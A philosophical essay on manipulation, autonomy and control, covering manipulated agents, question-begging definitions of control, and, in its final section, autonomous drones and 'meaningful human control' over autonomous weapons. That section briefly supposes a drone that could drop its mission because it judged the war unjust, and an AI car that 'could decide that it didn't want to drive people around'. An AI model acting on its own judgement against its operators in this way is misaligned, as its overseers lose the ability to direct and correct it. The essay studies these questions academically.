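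Of those who read that Bill grew up without Dr Z, 91 per cent agreed that he killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent of those who read that Dr Z had raised him. Sripada then used a statistical method, mediation analysis, to estimate how much participants' views about Bill's information and his deeper self accounted for this difference. In his fullest model, these views accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation, and the remaining direct effect was not statistically significant.

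Participants might have misunderstood how the manipulation worked, so Sripada gave 120 people a longer version of the story in a second study. It added that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White, and was not acting on an irresistible impulse. Average agreement with the statements about corrupted information was 30 per cent, compared with 63 per cent among participants in the first study who read about Dr Z's success. This time 66 per cent agreed that Bill acted of his own free will.

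The second study is the stronger evidence for the compatibilist explanation. Dr Z's plan was the same and equally successful, but far more people thought Bill was free once they learned that his mind worked normally. If people were responding only to his lack of ultimate control, this information should have made little difference.

The mediation analysis is less convincing, because two of the statements about Bill's deeper self also mention Dr Z. One is that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", and the other is that Dr Z constrained him. People who thought Dr Z's control made Bill unfree might well agree with both, whatever they thought about Bill's abilities. Some participants may also have decided first that Bill was unfree, and inferred from this that the killing did not reflect his real self. These possibilities are hard to separate statistically, and Sripada did not measure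 beliefs about ultimate control directly. Some effect of manipulation also remained in the second study, where 66 per cent is well below 91. Sripada attributes this remaining effect to views about Bill's deeper self, which the added paragraph changed very little.

The results matter most to an incompatibilist who leaves the first premise to intuition, as Cyr says she may. She could support it with a general argument such as the Consequence Argument, but Sripada points out that manipulation would then add nothing to her argument. The studies do not show whether Bill is really free. They also do not test the zygote case, which Sripada sets aside because Diana creates all of Ernie's attitudes and replaces none. He believes that such cases do not make the agent seem unfree, but Matheson reports that Ernie seems not to be responsible to many people.

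### Being subject to another's will

Garnett concludes that Ernie lacks one kind of autonomy, independence from foreign wills, but may still be responsible. A slave or a cult member has too little of this independence, and Garnett thinks that makes a person's life go worse.

On Garnett's account, someone can get a person to do something without subjecting her to a foreign will if she is able to understand the other's intentions and methods, and would not repudiate them if she knew of them. Someone who is happy for a charity to appeal to her emotions remains independent when she donates, even if the charity didn't rely on facts and figures. A religious believer who cares more about her faith than about evidence may lose some independence if someone forces her to listen to atheist arguments, even good ones.

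Independence comes in degrees. A person has less of it the more strongly she would reject the other person's intention, the more the influence raises the probability of her act, and the more specific the intention is. Parents who hope their daughter will be kind have a general aim and can only make her kindness somewhat more likely, whereas Diana intended one particular action and made it certain. Garnett can therefore explain why determinism makes Ernie's situation seem worse, since it allows Diana to be both precise and infallible. This explanation doesn't require saying that determinism threatens people whom no one controls in this way.

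Diana might have designed Ernie to be grateful to her. Garnett allows for this by requiring that the victim's acceptance of the influence not itself result from subjection to a foreign will. But Diana also arranged whatever attitude leads Ernie to accept her influence, so the same question arises about that attitude. Garnett adds that the test must reach a definite answer to rule out subjection, so if it never does, Ernie remains subject to Diana's will.

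Garnett does not think moral responsibility requires this sort of independence, and he uses Ernie's lack of it to support the hard-line view that Ernie is responsible. That lack is something wrong with Ernie's situation, and people may mistake it for a reason not to blame him. The comparison with Lenny makes this fairly plausible. The two men differ only in what their designers knew and intended, so it is hard to believe that Lenny deserves blame and Ernie does not. It is much easier to believe that only Ernie lives under someone else's will, because that depends on the other person's will as well as on what the two men are like.

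## When a definition of control has already decided the question of autonomy

Whether Diana controls Ernie, and whether the remote past controls everyone else, depends partly on how one defines control. One can easily choose a definition that gives the verdict one already favours. But a definition is not flawed merely because it implies a verdict about autonomy. A definition that never implied one could not help explain what autonomy is.

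### Why validity is not the fault

Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, imagines that Kyle doubts whether the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand and asks Paris to prove it. She replies that it is in New Zealand, and that therefore it is in New Zealand. Her argument is valid, because its premise cannot be true while its conclusion is false. But it lacks what Walton calls a probative function, because the premise gives Kyle no reason to accept what he doubted.

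Paris's premise and conclusion are the same proposition. Walton calls this equivalency circularity. In dependency circularity, the premise and conclusion differ, but someone who doubts the conclusion could accept the premise only by relying on that conclusion. Definitions of control that beg the question usually do so in this second way.

A critic who objects only that an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion is objecting to every valid argument. Peter van Inwagen, quoted by Pendergraft and Fischer, recalls that Roderick Chisholm, facing a charge of this kind, said he seemed to have been accused of "the fallacy of affirming the antecedent". Affirming the antecedent is a valid form of inference: if P then Q, P, therefore Q.

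Frank Jackson explained begging the question by considering what arguing is for. He suggested that arguing has a purpose besides rationally convincing someone, though Vilaró considers and rejects this suggestion in *A Pragmatic Definition of the Begging the Question Fallacy*. For Jackson, an arguer's choice of premises also indicates what evidence she has, and her hearer can often rely on that evidence without having seen it. In his 1987 book *Conditionals*, he held that an argument begs the question if any sane person who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs given which the evidence for the premises would be no evidence at all. Suppose a man argues that his brother is honest because everything his brother says is true, and his brother says he is honest. If the man's only evidence is his brother's word, nobody who doubts the brother's honesty will count it as evidence.

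Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Begging the question* (1999), also begins with the purposes of arguments. Ritola explains in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (2009) that Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes an argument, which is just premises and a conclusion, from the uses people make of it. On this account, someone begs the question if her belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reason for believing the conclusion. The same argument can therefore beg the question on one occasion and not on another. In Ritola's example, someone argues that Jones is a bachelor because he is a man who has never married. Her argument is good if she learned from the municipal register that he has never married, but bad if she once assumed from his appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and has since forgotten how she came to believe this.

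John Biro's account is about the propositions themselves: an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without already being justified in believing the conclusion. Ritola thinks we need both accounts. Two philosophers might examine a proof of God's existence without yet believing its premises or its conclusion, and notice that the premises rely on perceptions that would be trustworthy only if God existed. The proof is circular even though neither philosopher has based any belief on the conclusion.

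A definition of control can beg the question about autonomy in two ways. In the first, the writer arrived at the definition by thinking about the agent whose autonomy is in dispute, although other people could support it with better evidence. In the second, the writer arrived at it the same way and no better evidence exists.

### The independent-reason test

Pendergraft and Fischer propose that an argument begs the question if the arguer has no grounds for a crucial premise except ones that depend on her already accepting the conclusion. They reject the simpler definition, that an argument begs the question if nobody would accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion, because what people would accept is a matter of psychology, not evidence.

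They admit that it is hard to say exactly what makes a reason independent. It is not enough for the reason to differ from the conclusion, since the conclusion combined with an unrelated truth would then count as independent. We also cannot require that the reason not entail the conclusion, because that could exclude a reason just for being strong. They suggest subtracting the arguer's acceptance of the conclusion from her evidence and seeing what reasons remain, though these need not be decisive.

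We can test a definition of control by asking whether someone undecided about the agent's autonomy could have independent reason to accept it. The test concerns an undecided person because a firm opponent can always reject the definition by holding that its consequences are false. David Sanford's paper *Begging the Question* makes the related point that we usually understand the charge of question-begging in terms of the beliefs of the person, or sort of person, whom the arguer addresses.

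The arguer also has to give an independent reason, or at least have one. Pendergraft and Fischer observe that the same numbered premises can represent two arguments, one of which begs the question because the person making it appeals to no independent reason.

They also consider a stricter standard, which they think is probably unnecessary. It requires a contrastive reason, one that both supports the premise and undermines the relevant alternative. G. E. Moore argued that there is an external world by holding up his hands. What he saw and felt was a reason to believe that he had hands, but it did not count against the possibility that he was a brain in a vat.

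Whatever one thinks of Moore, the stricter standard is useful for definitions, because evidence may support most of a definition without supporting the clause that matters. The writer who defines control as power over one's conduct that owes nothing to any other agent could point out that this definition correctly describes drivers, darts players and people under hypnosis. But it would describe most of these cases just as well if it ended at "conduct". The cases give no reason to add the clause about other agents, and only that clause implies that a designed agent lacks control.

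A definition that fails the test may still be true. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, agrees with several epistemologists that reasoning may be permissible even if the reasoner cannot present it as an argument without begging the question. Someone may therefore be entitled to her view of control but unable to use it against people who disagree with her.

Pendergraft and Fischer apply their account to the Consequence Argument, which relies on the principle that a person can do something only if her doing it could follow the actual past under the actual laws of nature. David Lewis, Christopher Hill and Hilary Bok objected to this principle or one close to it, and Joseph Keim Campbell called an appeal to it "not so much an argument as an expression of incompatibilist belief".

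Pendergraft and Fischer support the principle with a story about Sam. On Monday, Sam saw a boy slip on the ice outside his house and hurt himself badly. Given his character and how upset he is, Sam would decide to go skating on Tuesday only if the accident had never happened. So it may be true that if he decided to go skating, the boy would not have been hurt. Yet this clearly gives Sam no reason to go. The principle explains why, because anything Sam does on Tuesday can only add to a past that contains the accident. Anyone who rejects the principle needs another explanation.

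Someone with no opinion about determinism could accept this reason, so the argument passes the test. The reason is not very strong, because a simpler explanation of Sam's case is that skating would do nothing to prevent Monday's accident. But Pendergraft and Fischer claim only to have made the principle plausible, and they assume for this purpose that nobody has the power to make the laws different.

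### Nature as a puppeteer

The neuroscientist Sam Harris argues in *Free Will* (2012) that prior causes determine what we do as a puppeteer determines what a puppet does. He says compatibilism amounts to the creed that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings". Dennett (2017), in *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, replies that other agents are only sometimes among the causes of our choices, and that the rest of our environment does not control us as a puppeteer would. When sunlight reflected from a ripe apple leads him to pick it, he says, he is controlling himself with the help of information from his surroundings, and nothing else is controlling him.

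Combined with Dennett's definition of control, this reply suggests the following argument:

1. Only something with aims for a thing can control it.
2. The past and the laws of nature have no aims.
3. So the past and the laws of nature do not control us.
4. If nothing else controls a person, and she can steer her own conduct, she is autonomous.
5. So people can be autonomous even if determinism is true.

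The first step has good independent support, since it fits what we ordinarily say about missiles, cranes and floods. Dennett adds a point from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory. Robinson Crusoe can plan by estimating probabilities while he is alone on his island, but once there is a second agent he also has to think about feedback, secrecy and the other's intentions. A rival, unlike a storm, may change course because Crusoe has found out where he is heading. Someone undecided about determinism could accept on these grounds that agents differ importantly from mere causes, and that "control" is a good word for what only agents do.

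The definition therefore does not beg the question. The fourth step decides the matter, and the definition does not support that step. Harris could accept the first three steps and still say that it makes no difference whether an agent or a mindless process fixes what people choose. Mindless things can also damage autonomy. A brain tumour has no aims, but it can leave a person unable to govern herself. The fourth step allows for this only if "can steer her own conduct" means more than that her limbs move as she intends.

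Dennett also points out that a person can steer her later choices, for example by clearing the house of sweets. Normal adults differ in their powers of self-control from people with serious deficiencies, and Dennett thinks this difference matters morally. These observations give an undecided reader some reason to accept the fourth step, but they do not show that self-control is all autonomy requires. An incompatibilist can agree that normal adults have something valuable that psychopaths lack.

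Harris accuses Dennett of a "bait and switch", because Dennett's improved idea of a person differs from what people feel themselves to be. Dennett answers that correcting a mistake is not cheating. When people discovered that the sun does not go round the earth, they did not conclude that there was no sun. He also doubts that most people share Harris's idea of free will, and cites a 2005 study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues in which 60 to 80 per cent of participants agreed with statements that fit compatibilism.

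Dennett's comparison is fair if the improved concept can do what people needed the old one for. The word "sun" still refers to the same bright object. Similarly, the ability to manage oneself may be all people need in order to hold one another to promises. But if they also wanted to be the original source of their own characters, no improved concept will give them that, and Dennett openly calls it nonsense to want it.

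Few people would think determinism threatened the simple self-control that Dennett attributes to bacteria and oak trees, so the argument would be too easy if autonomy were only that. In his 2019 lecture, Dennett describes a more demanding kind of autonomy. He accepts Harris's line that a puppet is free as long as it loves its strings, provided that loving them includes protecting them from anyone who might want to pull them, which requires keeping one's thoughts private.

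### Ultimate control

Galen Strawson argued in 1986, and in later papers, that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything. He wrote about responsibility, but we can restate his regress in terms of control and add a step about autonomy:

1. What a person does results from the way she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to have ultimate control over what she does, she must have ultimate control over the way she is.
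3. For that, she must have chosen to be that way, on the basis of some principles of choice.
4. She must then have had ultimate control over those principles too, and so must have chosen them on the basis of earlier principles, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody has ultimate control.
6. Autonomy requires ultimate control.
7. So nobody is autonomous.

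The regress does not depend on determinism, since it would also apply to an agent whose choices happened partly by chance. Robert Kane tries to stop it. Roughly, he holds that to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. If determinism is true, no one can meet this condition, because everything a person does had sufficient causes before she was born. But Kane thinks that some difficult choices have no sufficient cause, and that people form their characters by making them, so ultimate responsibility is possible for agents who make such choices.

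In both versions, the claim that autonomy requires ultimate control decides the matter. If it is part of the definition of control, it fails the test, because we ordinarily say that a driver controls her car without thinking that she created herself, and engineers and psychologists study control without tracing it to its ultimate origins. McKenna complains that such a condition only expresses an incompatibilist intuition. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, he allows that it might still be true, but incompatibilists would have to establish it by some other argument.

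They could try to support it with a general principle. Van Inwagen's "direct argument", which McKenna discusses, relies on the idea that a person is responsible for the necessary consequence of a fact only if she is responsible for the fact itself. For example, nobody is responsible for a cobra's biting John on his thirtieth birthday, or for the fact that he will die if it does. So nobody is responsible for his death that day. McKenna objects that we can't learn anything about agents from the example, because John does not do anything when he dies of a snakebite. But if we choose an example in which the consequence is somebody's deliberate act, compatibilists will say that it assumes what they deny. *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) makes a similar objection to the principle behind the Consequence Argument, that the examples which don't beg the question are not enough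 to support it.

A better defence of ultimate control starts from the kind of responsibility it is meant to support. Galen Strawson illustrated this responsibility by saying that, if we had it, it could make sense for some people to deserve eternal torment in hell and others eternal bliss in heaven. Many people who are undecided about autonomy would agree that nobody could deserve eternal torment for acts that ultimately came from a character she had no part in making. This gives an independent reason to think that such extreme desert requires ultimate control. It doesn't show that a person needs ultimate control to govern her own life, or to deserve some annoyance when she breaks a promise.

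Susan Wolf gives a separate reason not to require ultimate control. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she criticises the view that responsible agents must be autonomous, in the sense that nothing outside them determines their deepest selves. Wolf argues that an agent with this sort of autonomy would have to be able to act against reason even when there was no reason to do so. Suppose a father sees his daughter fall into a pond and jumps in because he loves her and sees that she will drown if he doesn't. If he could also have stood by for no reason at all, it is hard to see why that ability would make him freer, or why he should want it. Wolf thinks responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which the father has even if he could not have stood by.

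A reader can consider the example of the father without first deciding whether determinism is compatible with autonomy, so Wolf does not beg the question. But her criticism works best against people who think autonomy requires an ability to do otherwise whatever one's reasons are. Someone who wants to be the ultimate source of her character may not want an ability to act irrationally. She may only want her good reasons to appeal to her because of something she did, not because of her genes and her parents. Strawson's regress suggests that she cannot have this, but that does not make it foolish to want it.

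### Controlling influences

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) gives an account of autonomy for hospitals and research. They hold that a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. The last two conditions come in degrees. A patient can autonomously consent to treatment without understanding everything about it or being free of all influence, as long as she understands enough and is free enough.

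Everything then depends on which influences are controlling. Someone could use their third condition in a bad argument:

1. An act is autonomous only if it does not result from a controlling influence.
2. An influence is controlling if it takes away a person's self-direction.
3. The surgeon's warning took away the patient's self-direction when she agreed to the operation.
4. So she did not agree autonomously.

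The second step makes "controlling" mean roughly the same as "destroying autonomy", so one must already think that the patient was not autonomous to accept the third step. If the patient's sister doubts this, calling the influences controlling will give her no new reason to believe it.

Faden and Beauchamp avoid arguing this way by distinguishing three kinds of influence. Coercion uses a credible threat of harm so severe that the person cannot resist acting to avoid it, and it is always controlling. Persuasion works by appealing to reasons and is never controlling. Manipulation covers most influence between the two, such as deception and some offers, and is more controlling the harder it is for the person to resist.

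Much of this passes the test. The patient's sister can find out whether the surgeon threatened to withdraw all further care, and how frightened the patient was, before she decides whether the consent was autonomous. She may also have independent reason to think it matters how hard the pressure was to resist, because we excuse people who hand over money at gunpoint more readily than people who give in to a persistent salesman.

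Persuasion is harder to classify by resistibility. Suppose the surgeon shows the patient a scan and explains that her appendix is about to burst. She may be no more able to refuse the operation than a victim of coercion is to refuse a gunman. If resistibility were the whole test, a sufficiently good reason would be a controlling influence. Faden and Beauchamp avoid this result by treating persuasion separately, as leading someone through appeals to reason to accept something freely and as her own. Their account is circular here if we must judge whether the patient was autonomous before we can tell whether she accepted the surgeon's advice freely and as her own.

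One could remove those words and say that the surgeon persuades the patient if he gives her what he believes are good reasons and relies only on her understanding of them. The sister could check whether he did this. The claim that persuasion never makes an act less autonomous would then be substantive and open to dispute. Garnett's religious believer, who is forced to listen to atheist arguments, may be a counterexample.

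The revised account also gives a plausible verdict on Beth, whose values the dean secretly changed. The brainwashing did not work through her understanding of any reasons, and she could not resist it because she did not know about it. We can establish both facts without settling whether she is now autonomous. The cases of the stroke victim and Athena are still relevant to whether these facts make her values non-autonomous.

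### Control as whatever responsibility requires

Some philosophers define control, or free will, by its connection with responsibility. Information Philosopher's page *Moral Responsibility* quotes Derk Pereboom as saying that free will is "understood as the control condition for moral responsibility". It also quotes Fischer's remark that some philosophers start with responsibility and "work back" to a notion of freedom that has no independent content. A definition of this sort could support the following argument about Sher's example, in which a woman leaves her dog in a hot car and forgets about it:

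1. Control is whatever relation to her conduct a person must have in order to be morally responsible for it.
2. So nobody is morally responsible for anything without control.
3. The woman is morally responsible for forgetting the dog.
4. So she had control over forgetting it.
5. To control one's own conduct is to be autonomous in it.
6. So she forgot the dog autonomously.

The first step makes the control principle, that responsibility requires control, true by definition. Nobody could then use the woman as a counterexample, as Sher does, because whatever made her responsible would count as control. The definition also can't help us find out whether she is responsible, because we would have to know that before we could tell whether she had control.

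The argument reaches its conclusion about autonomy by changing the meaning of "control". The fifth step is plausible if "control" means steering one's conduct, but in the first step the word means only whatever responsibility turns out to require. If it has that meaning throughout, the fifth step amounts to the claim that everyone who is responsible for an act is autonomous in it. Fischer, Oshana and McKenna all reject that claim, so a definition cannot settle it.

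Even so, such definitions can be useful. A detective may use "the burglar" to mean whoever broke into the house. It is then true by definition that the burglar broke in, but the detective still has to find out who he was. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza looked for whatever kind of control responsibility requires. They proposed guidance control, which has its own description in terms of mechanisms and reasons. Critics could then use cases like that of Fred, who stayed at home because of his agoraphobia, to test the claim that responsibility requires guidance control.

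In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna defines free will as persons' unique ability to control their conduct in the strongest manner necessary for moral responsibility. Although this definition mentions responsibility, "control" has its own meaning in it, so the definition does not guarantee that responsibility requires control. If Angela Smith is right that people can be responsible for attitudes simply because those attitudes express their judgements, this responsibility may not require any ability to control anything. McKenna notes that van Inwagen prefers to define free will as the ability to do otherwise, but he thinks his own argument works with either definition.

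Information Philosopher objects that such definitions conflate free will, which it treats as a factual question about the mind, with moral responsibility, which it treats as a question for ethics. The objection is fair against someone who argues that nobody deserves blame and concludes that nobody controls what he does in the ordinary sense, but not against someone who says clearly that by "control" he means whatever blame requires, and then investigates what that is.

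### When a good analysis implies the verdict

A philosopher whose account of control implies that some agent is not autonomous can reply to critics that a good analysis ought to have consequences. For example, a biologist's account of mammals implies that whales are mammals. This does not beg the question against someone who believes that whales are fish, because the biologist can support her account with cows, bats and mice, and with the many features shared by animals that feed their young on milk. Someone undecided about whales could accept the account for these reasons before considering what it implies about them.

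This reply succeeds if whatever supports the account also supports the feature that produces the verdict. The biologist could not defend "a mammal is a land animal that feeds its young on milk" by pointing only to cows and mice, because these do not show that "land" belongs in the definition. Incompatibilists who include ultimate origins in their definition of control have the same difficulty if they rely only on ordinary examples of control. So do compatibilists if they define control without reference to its history and then cite darts players to show that Beth's history does not matter.

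Another general reply is that we can explain concepts together without explaining each in terms of simpler ones. P. F. Strawson's *Analysis and Metaphysics* (1992) contrasts reductive analysis with connective analysis. Reductive analysis breaks a concept down into ideas that we can understand without it. Connective analysis traces the links between a concept and others that may be just as basic, so it may eventually return to the concept it started with. Strawson thought that such a circle could still be illuminating if it was wide enough, though a very small one might teach us nothing.

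Buying and selling are a simple example of two concepts that explain each other. Nobody could fully understand what it is to buy a house without understanding that someone sells it, and the reverse is also true. Both concepts are also connected with money, promises and ownership. But we can still find out who bought a particular house by checking who paid and who now has the deeds.

Autonomy, control and responsibility may be related in a similar way. We might understand responsibility partly through the resentment and gratitude people feel towards one another, and control partly through the excuses that make resentment inappropriate. We might understand some of those excuses, such as hypnosis, as cases in which a person was not governing herself. This connects the three concepts not only with one another but also with injuries, apologies and what hypnotised people can do. Fischer and Ravizza's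 requirement that an agent see herself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes may be acceptable for the same reason, even if it does not reduce responsibility to anything simpler.

The appeal to connective analysis successfully defends circular explanations. We may explain autonomy to a child by mentioning control, and control by mentioning autonomy, provided that we also give her plenty of examples. Walton treats the difference between explaining and arguing as a central problem in diagnosing circular reasoning. An explanation may help someone understand a claim she already accepts, but an argument should give her a reason to accept a claim she doubts.

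An argument about whether a disputed agent is autonomous needs a premise that can be assessed without first deciding that question. Suppose a writer says that Ernie lacks control because he is not autonomous, and that he is not autonomous because he lacks control. Saying that control and autonomy belong to a network of concepts does not help, because the writer has used only the connection between these two, and both are in doubt in Ernie's case. The writer could instead claim that Ernie cannot change his mind when he learns new facts. This is false of Ernie as Mele describes him, but someone undecided about Ernie's autonomy could investigate it.

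If an account has implications that its supporters did not want, that is also some evidence of its independence. Fischer and Ravizza were willing to say that Fred was responsible for staying at home, which suggests that they had not designed their account merely to match their judgements about such cases. But a philosopher may accept an awkward result simply to protect a theory, so this evidence is weak unless the account has other support.

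### Repairing an account

A writer can often repair a question-begging account by specifying which kind of control he means. "The cult controls its members" might mean that it threatens them, that it chooses what they read, that it shaped their values in childhood, or that it could overrule any decision they made. Members who live under a threat may still know what they want, and members whose values the cult shaped may have nothing to fear from it. Once the writer specifies the kind of control, readers can check whether the cult has it. They can also notice if he gives evidence of one kind but draws a conclusion that follows only from another.

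It also helps to say what an account of control is for. Faden and Beauchamp want to know when a patient's consent is good enough for a surgeon to proceed. Requiring ultimate control would be useless for that purpose, since no patient would ever meet the requirement and surgeons would have to decide on some other basis. The same objection fails against Galen Strawson, who wants to know whether anyone could deserve eternal torment, because finding that nobody has the control such desert requires would answer his question. A writer who borrows a definition of control therefore has to show that it suits their own purpose.

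The writer then needs a separate argument that the relation he has named supports or undermines autonomy. Consider the man whose designer raised him from infancy to want certain things. We can restate the argument against his autonomy without using the word "control":

1. A person does not hold an aim autonomously if he could not reconsider it when he learned that it rested on a mistake.
2. The designer raised this man so that he could not reconsider his aim of serving her, whatever he learned.
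3. So he does not hold that aim autonomously.

The first premise is close to one of Weimer's conditions, and his case of Luther and the forged biblical passages gives an undecided reader some reason to accept it. The second premise is a factual claim about the man. We might test it by showing him that the designer lied about her reasons for raising him and seeing whether he can take this in. If he reconsiders his aim, the argument fails, even though the designer chose his upbringing.

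Someone may still think that the man lacks autonomy because another person chose his aims. She will need a different first premise, that no aim is autonomous if someone else intentionally instilled it. She can support this premise with Beth's case, but she will also have to explain why a girl whose parents deliberately taught her to be kind may hold that value autonomously.

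## Applying the concepts to artificial systems

The people who build a robot choose its first aims. If an aim can't be autonomous when someone else intentionally instilled it, then every robot lacks autonomy with respect to some of its aims, however well it reasons. If autonomy depends instead on whether an agent can reconsider its aims, some robots might be autonomous and others not. Engineers call many machines "autonomous" without settling this question, because they use the word in a different sense.

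### Operational autonomy

Hakli and Mäkelä explain in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that autonomy in artificial intelligence and robotics usually means a machine's ability to perceive its environment, act independently of an external operator, and learn from experience so that it can survive and do its tasks better. This definition suits someone buying a warehouse robot who wants to know how much supervision it will need. But a machine can have this operational autonomy without having chosen its tasks. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore think this kind of autonomy is not relevant to moral responsibility, which philosophers usually take to require something like a capacity to choose one's goals.

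The owner of an operationally autonomous machine may still control what it does. Suppose a woman has a robot mower that plans its own route and steers around the flowerpots. She marks the edge of the lawn, chooses the height of the grass, and can stop the mower from her phone. She controls the state of the lawn, while the mower controls its path from minute to minute. She may have more control over the lawn than if she steered the mower herself, because she would then miss strips.

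Di Nucci (2016), in *Are drones out of control?*, makes a similar point about military drones. He argues that people misunderstand control if they think delegating tasks to a machine must reduce overall control. He is right about machines that reliably do what their owners want, but it is different if nobody can tell what the machine will do or stop it when it goes wrong.

Dennett uses "autonomous" more strictly. He told April Cashin-Garbutt, in *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* (2019), that the self-driving cars people were developing would not be completely autonomous, because such a car would be "very much a slave". An autonomous car could decide that it didn't want to drive people around and do something else instead. The reason it doesn't drive them matters, because a car with a flat battery doesn't drive people around either.

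### A drone with its controls on board

In the same interview, Dennett describes a thought experiment about a drone that a human pilot operates remotely. Engineers move her powers of control onto the drone one at a time, and we have to say which powers they should move, and in what order, for the drone to be autonomous once they cut the "puppet strings". He wants to get rid of the idea that a person has an inner witness who watches a screen and works the controls. The pilot does sit at a screen, so replacing her piece by piece shows what such a witness would have to consist of.

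*growing autonomy 2* (Bortolotti, 2019) describes a four-stage version that Dennett and Keith Frankish presented to explain consciousness and autonomy. We can also ask at each stage who is responsible for what the drone does. Suppose it destroys a farmer's tractor because it, or the pilot, mistook the tractor for a missile launcher.

Before the engineers move anything, the pilot controls the drone. She sees where it is going and corrects its course, and the drone does not govern itself at all. If she fires at the tractor, she is responsible unless she has an excuse, such as a frozen picture on her screen.

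The first stage is the Recogniser, a drone with sensors, detectors for various features of its surroundings, and controllers that compete to determine its movements. Its engineers send it out, review its performance and tune it, but it can't acquire new recognition skills. As long as the radio link works and the pilot can override the drone, she shares control of it, like a driving instructor with her own pedals. Without the link, the drone corrects its own course, but people still control much of what it does, because the engineers decided what it treats as a launcher and a commander decides where to send it. Its autonomy is only operational. If it hits a tractor, the engineers are to blame if they knew that it confused tractors with launchers and told no one, but the commander is to blame if they warned him and he sent it over farmland anyway.

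The second stage, the Regulator, can generate new detectors and controllers, and it monitors its own responses. The drone may learn to find launchers under camouflage nets, and also learn something that makes it fire at tractors under tarpaulins. The engineers have lost some control, because they can no longer predict everything it will respond to. Being harder to predict does not make the drone self-governing, since a roulette wheel is also hard to predict. Although the engineers could not have foreseen this particular mistake, they could have foreseen that the drone would learn things nobody had tested, so they may be to blame for releasing it without a way to call it back.

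Bortolotti says little about the third stage, the Reporter, except that it is more complex. Its name suggests that it can tell others what it has detected and done. If so, people may have more control over it, since the pilot can ask what the drone has found before letting it fire. But its reports do not show that it can answer for itself. Dennett compares having free will to belonging to a "moral agents club", which excludes small children and animals because we cannot move them with reasons. To find out whether the Reporter could join, we might explain to it how much a farmer depends on his tractor and see whether that changes what it does next.

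The last stage, the Ruminator, interprets signals that it generates itself. According to Dennett and Frankish, it has information about its own reactions, and it becomes conscious of its picture of the world by representing that picture. If it also remembers its past judgements, it might conclude that firing at the tractor had seemed like a good idea at the time, and change how it chooses targets. This ability to evaluate its earlier evaluations, which Dennett regards as very intelligent, would give the Ruminator much of what self-control requires.

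Whether the Ruminator governs itself depends on how much it can reconsider. If it can revise its way of finding launchers but not its aim of destroying them, it resembles the self-driving car that has to go wherever its passengers want. If it could give up the mission because it came to think the war unjust, it would be more like a soldier who refuses to fight. Such a Ruminator would understand moral reasons and be able to act on them, so it might be responsible for destroying the tractor. The commander might be responsible too, just as Diana can be to blame for a murder she designed Ernie to commit.

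Dennett also holds, in a talk announced by CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), that moral responsibility is a status that cultures evolved and maintain, like ownership, and is no less real for that. But on his view, only those able to respond to reasons can hold this status, so a society could not make a drone responsible just by declaring it so. Declaring the Recogniser responsible, for example, would not enable it to understand a complaint.

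Moving a drone's controls on board does not in itself make the drone autonomous, although a thought experiment in the forum post *autonomy freedom and control* can suggest that it does. The post contrasts a remote-controlled drone with an autonomous one, whose own circuits at least partly determine what it does. Suppose a computer on the pilot's desk fires the drone's missiles at anything with a certain outline, and engineers move that computer into the drone. An enemy can no longer jam the signal, but the drone will fire at the same things as before, so it is no more self-governing.

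### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons began to demand that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) say that policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what this meant, and offer one.

They argue that it isn't enough for a person to be present, or even for her to make a difference to what happens. A soldier whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on makes a difference, but may have no idea what he is approving. Some writers think a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require this, because people can control things at a distance and through machines. They propose two necessary conditions:

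- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person also understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may fairly blame or praise her for its effects.

The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds, roughly, that a person knows something only if she believes it, would not have believed it if it had been false, and would still believe it if it were still true in slightly different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would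 have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking wolves. A weapon that spares schools only because the schools in its training pictures had red roofs would have the same fault. The commander wants schools spared because there are children inside, and the weapon would not be responding to that reason.

The tracking and tracing conditions come from Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, which an agent has when he acts from a reasons-responsive mechanism that is his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so tracking corresponds to reasons-responsiveness and tracing to owning the mechanism. Tracing also allows responsibility to rest on an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's choice to drink.

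Fischer and Ravizza require one agent to meet both conditions, but the adapted account allows the system to track one person's reasons while another person understands it. A self-driving car might follow the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic laws, although only an engineer knows how it works and only a passenger is in it. The car could meet both conditions without anyone controlling the journey as a driver does. That may be good enough for road safety, but it is less clear that anyone has the control that would make it fair to blame them for a crash.

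How well a system tracks reasons also depends on where people use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. This fits Shepherd's view that an agent's degree of control depends on which circumstances one counts. But meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander doesn't care whom a weapon kills, and so knowingly uses one that can't tell soldiers from civilians, the weapon tracks his bad reasons and he is to blame for the deaths.

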